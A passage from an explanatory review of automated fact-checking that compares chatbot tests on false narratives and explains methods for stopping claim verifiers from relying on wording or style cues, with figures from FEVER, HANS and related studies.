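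NewsGuard had also already investigated the narratives. Abu-Fadel describes separate research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Some of the chatbots' success may therefore come from retrieving a published correction or having been trained on one. Nobody in NPR's test kept adjusting a story until a chatbot accepted it, as a determined attacker might.

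Other tests give very different figures. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study of four chatbots, in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, though only about 36% contained a factual error. The tests use different questions, chatbots and definitions of failure, so they don't show whether chatbots are improving.

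The language of the question also matters. NPR asked its questions only in English. NewsGuard describes a case in which the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, asked in Mandarin about a supposed mass petition against Taiwan's president, cited Russian state media in support of the false story.

NPR's result is compatible with Schlichtkrull's because his models saw one document about an invented situation and couldn't search for anything else, while NPR's chatbots could look for other accounts of real events. Even when a chatbot debunks a claim correctly, it may not have used its sources properly. NPR cites a study of Google's AI summaries in which the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims.

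### Reweighting the training claims

Most defences against shortcuts in claims change how the verifier learns. Schuster and colleagues, who identified the giveaway phrases in FEVER, also tried to make them useless by giving some training examples more weight than others. Each example starts with a weight of 1, and the method adds a non-negative amount α to it. For each phrase and verdict, it calculates

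bias = total weight of claims with the phrase and the verdict / total weight of claims with the phrase

It then searches for values of α that minimise each phrase's largest bias, with a penalty for large values of α. During training, the model's error on each example is multiplied by 1 + α.

Suppose "did not" occurs in 80 refuted claims and 20 supported ones. If each of the 20 supported claims gets a weight of 4, both groups have a total weight of 80, and the phrase no longer predicts the verdict. The method has to balance all the phrases at once, because each claim contains many. The weights can also magnify mistakes, since a wrong label on one of those 20 claims would count four times.

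In FEVER's training data, reweighting reduced the share of claims containing "did not" that were refuted from 83% to 35%, and the other nine giveaway phrases ended up between 30% and 35%. These shares are close to an even split among three verdicts, so the phrases had almost stopped predicting the verdict. But BERT's accuracy on the new symmetric pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, still far below its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims. The model may have relied on combinations of phrases, as Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection to balancing would suggest, or on stored knowledge.

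### Letting a second model absorb the cue

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a method called a product of experts. It works in four steps:

1. Train a claim-only model, which can learn the giveaway phrases but never sees the evidence.
2. Give the main model both the claim and the evidence.
3. Multiply the two models' probabilities for each verdict, rescale them to add up to 1, and train the main model on the errors of this combined prediction.
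4. Discard the claim-only model and use the main model by itself.

Suppose a claim contains "did not", so the claim-only model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 and "supported" 0.1, while the main model gives each 0.5. The combined probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the correct verdict is "refuted", the error (the negative logarithm of that verdict's probability) is only 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. Training therefore does little to make the main model associate "did not" with "refuted".

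If the evidence supports the claim, the error is 2.30. The main model would have to give "supported" a probability of 0.9 just to bring the combined prediction to 0.5. It can't reach 0.9 by relying on the phrase, so training pushes it strongly towards using the evidence.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a simpler version that multiplies the main model's error by (1 − b)², where b is the claim-only model's probability for the correct verdict. An example with b = 0.9 counts 1% as much as usual. The simpler version raised BERT's accuracy on symmetric data from 56.49% to 64.02%, compared with 66.25% for the product of experts.

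Both versions need someone to identify the cue first. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced the claim-only model with a very small language model that received the full input, expecting a weak model to learn mostly shortcuts. They trained it on the inference dataset MNLI and examined 1,000 of its confident mistakes. In 43% of them, it had wrongly predicted contradiction for a hypothesis containing a negation, and in another 43% it had wrongly predicted entailment for a pair with high word overlap. The model had learned both of these well-known shortcuts without the researchers specifying either one.

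### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Utama and colleagues reran reweighting and the product of experts alongside their own method, which makes a model less confident on examples whose label it could guess from a cue. They averaged five runs of each method. The table compares their results with those of the original studies. All figures are percentages for BERT. The symmetric dataset has two versions, and the original studies may not have used exactly the same test pairs.

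| Study and training method | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric data | Symmetric data, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reweighting study: ordinary training | 86.2 | 58.3 | |
| Original reweighting study: reweighting | 84.6 | 61.6 | |
| Original product study: ordinary training | 85.99 | 56.49 | |
| Original product study: product of experts | 86.46 or 84.46 | 66.25 | |
| Rerun: ordinary training | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
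| Rerun: reweighting | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| Rerun: product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Rerun: reduced confidence | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

The 2019 version of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' paper reports 86.46% on ordinary data, a slight improvement, but Sanh and colleagues quote the result as 84.46%, a loss of about 1.5 points. The lower figure is more plausible because the rerun also showed a loss, of 2.5 points.

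The product of experts gained 9.8 points on symmetric data in the original study but only 3.8 in the rerun. The reruns varied by one or two points, so they don't show that any of the three methods is clearly better than the others on this test. Switching to the second version of the data raised the ordinary model's score by 6.5 points, more than any of the methods did in the rerun, so scores from the two versions can't be meaningfully compared.

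Utama and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on ordinary data to the small training signal from easy examples. When the claim-only model already gets an example right, the main model learns little from it, which effectively shrinks the training set. Some of the lost accuracy came from guessing verdicts from the claim alone and isn't worth keeping. But some examples that happen to contain a cue could also teach the model how evidence supports a claim, and it may miss the chance to learn this from them.

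A defence can also replace one bias with another. On PAWS, a test of scrambled sentence pairs, the product of experts raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on true paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%. The average of the two rose from about 53% to 60%, which shows some real improvement, but much of the gain on pairs with different meanings came from labelling fewer pairs as paraphrases.

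Sanh and colleagues show that developers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Training BERT on a mixture of its own error and the combined error produced results between those of training on either error alone.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS, hypothesis follows | HANS, hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Mixture | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |

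The right choice for a fact-checking system depends on the claims its users submit. A developer who expects evasive claims might accept the three-point loss in the last row, but one who expects claims similar to the training data probably would not.

### Whether the cue is gone or only hidden

None of these methods deletes the cue from the model, and deleting it would be a mistake, because a verifier that couldn't represent "did not" would misread the claim. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues object similarly to an earlier method that tried to erase whatever information allowed a hypothesis-only model to succeed. They argue that some of that information is necessary for the task, and note that the method made models worse on the difficult part of SNLI.

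Debiasing aims to stop a phrase from determining the verdict by itself, and there is some evidence of progress. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that their debiased models' predictions correlated less with those of the models that saw only the cue. When Utama and colleagues recombined a debiased inference model with its cue-based model after training, ordinary accuracy returned to normal, but so did the original poor score on HANS. At least part of the shortcut had apparently been captured by the cue-based model instead of the main one.

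Neither result shows how much of the link between cue and verdict remains in the main model. A remaining link might have little effect when the evidence is clear but influence the verdict when the retriever finds nothing useful. Testing a debiased verifier with irrelevant evidence would help to settle this. If the model had lost the link, it should no longer answer "refuted" more often for claims containing "did not" than for other claims. Another test would be to resume ordinary training and measure how quickly the shortcut returns.

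CLEVER, a method that Liu and colleagues describe, separately trains a claim-only model and a main model that takes both the claim and the evidence, then subtracts the first model's output from the second's at prediction time. The main model can therefore still rely on the cue, but the claim-only model has to stay in the system after training. According to the survey, this method raised BERT's accuracy on adversarial supported and refuted claims by around 10 points.

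### Training on contrasting pairs

The methods above adjust how a model learns from biased examples. Contrastive training adds examples on which the shortcut fails. It pairs each claim with two similar pieces of evidence, one supporting the claim and one refuting it, as in the VitaminC dataset from Schuster and colleagues.

Suppose a claim appears in two training examples, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that does not. A model that ignores the evidence must give both examples the same probability p for "supported". Its total error is −ln(p) − ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.39. A model that reads the evidence can bring the error close to zero. Training therefore favours using the evidence, however strongly the claim's wording suggests one verdict.

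Writing such pairs by hand is expensive. CrossAug generates them automatically by using a model to write a negative version of a claim, then editing the evidence to match. Liu and colleagues report that CrossAug did better than reweighting and the product of experts. They also report that Atanasova and colleagues used contrastive training and altered examples to improve the detection of missing evidence by up to 16.83 macro-F1 points.

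Studies from 2026 applied the same principle to language-model verifiers, with mixed results. Deng and colleagues trained a model on examples with evidence removed, and it learned to abstain when it should. Aarnes and Setty trained theirs on examples with altered numbers, and it learned to notice false figures but became worse at judging changes in real evidence.

FEVER's cues may also be easier to counter than those in real claims. Thorne and Vlachos observe that the cues in two collections of real claims reflect political viewpoints rather than annotators' habits. Writing a claim's opposite removes a link between "did not" and falsehood, but a link between a politician's name and falsehood may remain if both versions contain the name and the rest of the data keeps its original imbalance. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) therefore advises developers of practical systems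 not to test them only on FEVER.

### Changing the style of the text

A text's style, like its phrases, can act as a cue. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied models that classify news and social media posts as true or false. They had a language model rewrite the texts with a particular tone, sentiment or choice of words. In the training data, one style was mostly paired with true texts and another with false ones, and the test data reversed the pairing.

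On average across 16 datasets, BERT's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 8.8% when the cue was a formal or informal tone, and to 7.0% when it was simple or complex vocabulary. Three detectors designed to resist biases did little better. Accuracy so far below chance shows that the models had learned to classify almost entirely by style. An attacker could not necessarily cause such a drop in a deployed system by rewriting a post, because the experiment also arranged the styles in the training data.

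Accuracy changed much less for two language models that worked from instructions. Mistral's went from 53.9% to 54.3%, whether the cue was tone or vocabulary. The two models had not been trained on the altered data, so they could not learn the reversed pattern, and an accuracy of 54% had little room to fall.

The proposed defence uses a language model to create three kinds of alternative text:

- A paraphrase, which varies the wording.
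- A factual summary, which keeps the main assertions and drops most of the style.
- A version with neutral sentiment.

The true or false label stays the same, so a classifier is less likely to associate that label with a particular style. Wan and colleagues report that this consistently made five classifiers more robust to the injected styles.

Such rewriting could be useful in a fact-checker, but it can remove facts along with style. A summary that turns "may reduce the risk" into "reduces the risk" changes the claim, and a neutral version of a web page may hide signs that its author is unreliable. Developers would need to check the rewritten texts as carefully as they check paraphrases in an invariance test.

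A classifier also can't tell from neutral wording whether a claim is true. One of the paper's examples, "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", is false, but nothing about its style is suspicious. Without evidence, a classifier can reject it only by using stored knowledge.

### Defences against misleading pages

Liu and colleagues found defences for 13 of the 53 attacks in their 2025 survey, including ten of the 38 claim attacks and two of the 13 evidence attacks. Their table lists eight defences for the symmetric test set alone. Researchers have thus put the most effort into a weakness that is easy to measure, and much less into defending against misleading pages, which outsiders can publish. The survey's counts don't include later defences.

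Making a verifier follow its evidence more closely could make this problem worse. A verifier that ignores its stored knowledge and trusts the retrieved page will reach the wrong verdict if the page is false. The training methods above teach a verifier to connect a claim with the evidence, but not to decide which evidence to trust.

One of the two evidence defences in the survey, a system called Quin+, changes the retriever by combining dense and keyword search. This makes pages that merely resemble the claim less likely to crowd out the evidence, and it also improved the final verdicts. Schlichtkrull describes another method for when an attacker controls some but not all of the retrieved passages. It prevents the attacker's passages from hiding the information in the others, but the model may still rely on the false ones.

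He also recommends checking a database of earlier fact-checks, which a deployed system can use even though benchmarks usually exclude them. For a new falsehood, the system has to find independent evidence and assess its source. If it finds no such evidence, it should answer "not enough information", even when the only page available states the claim clearly and confidently.
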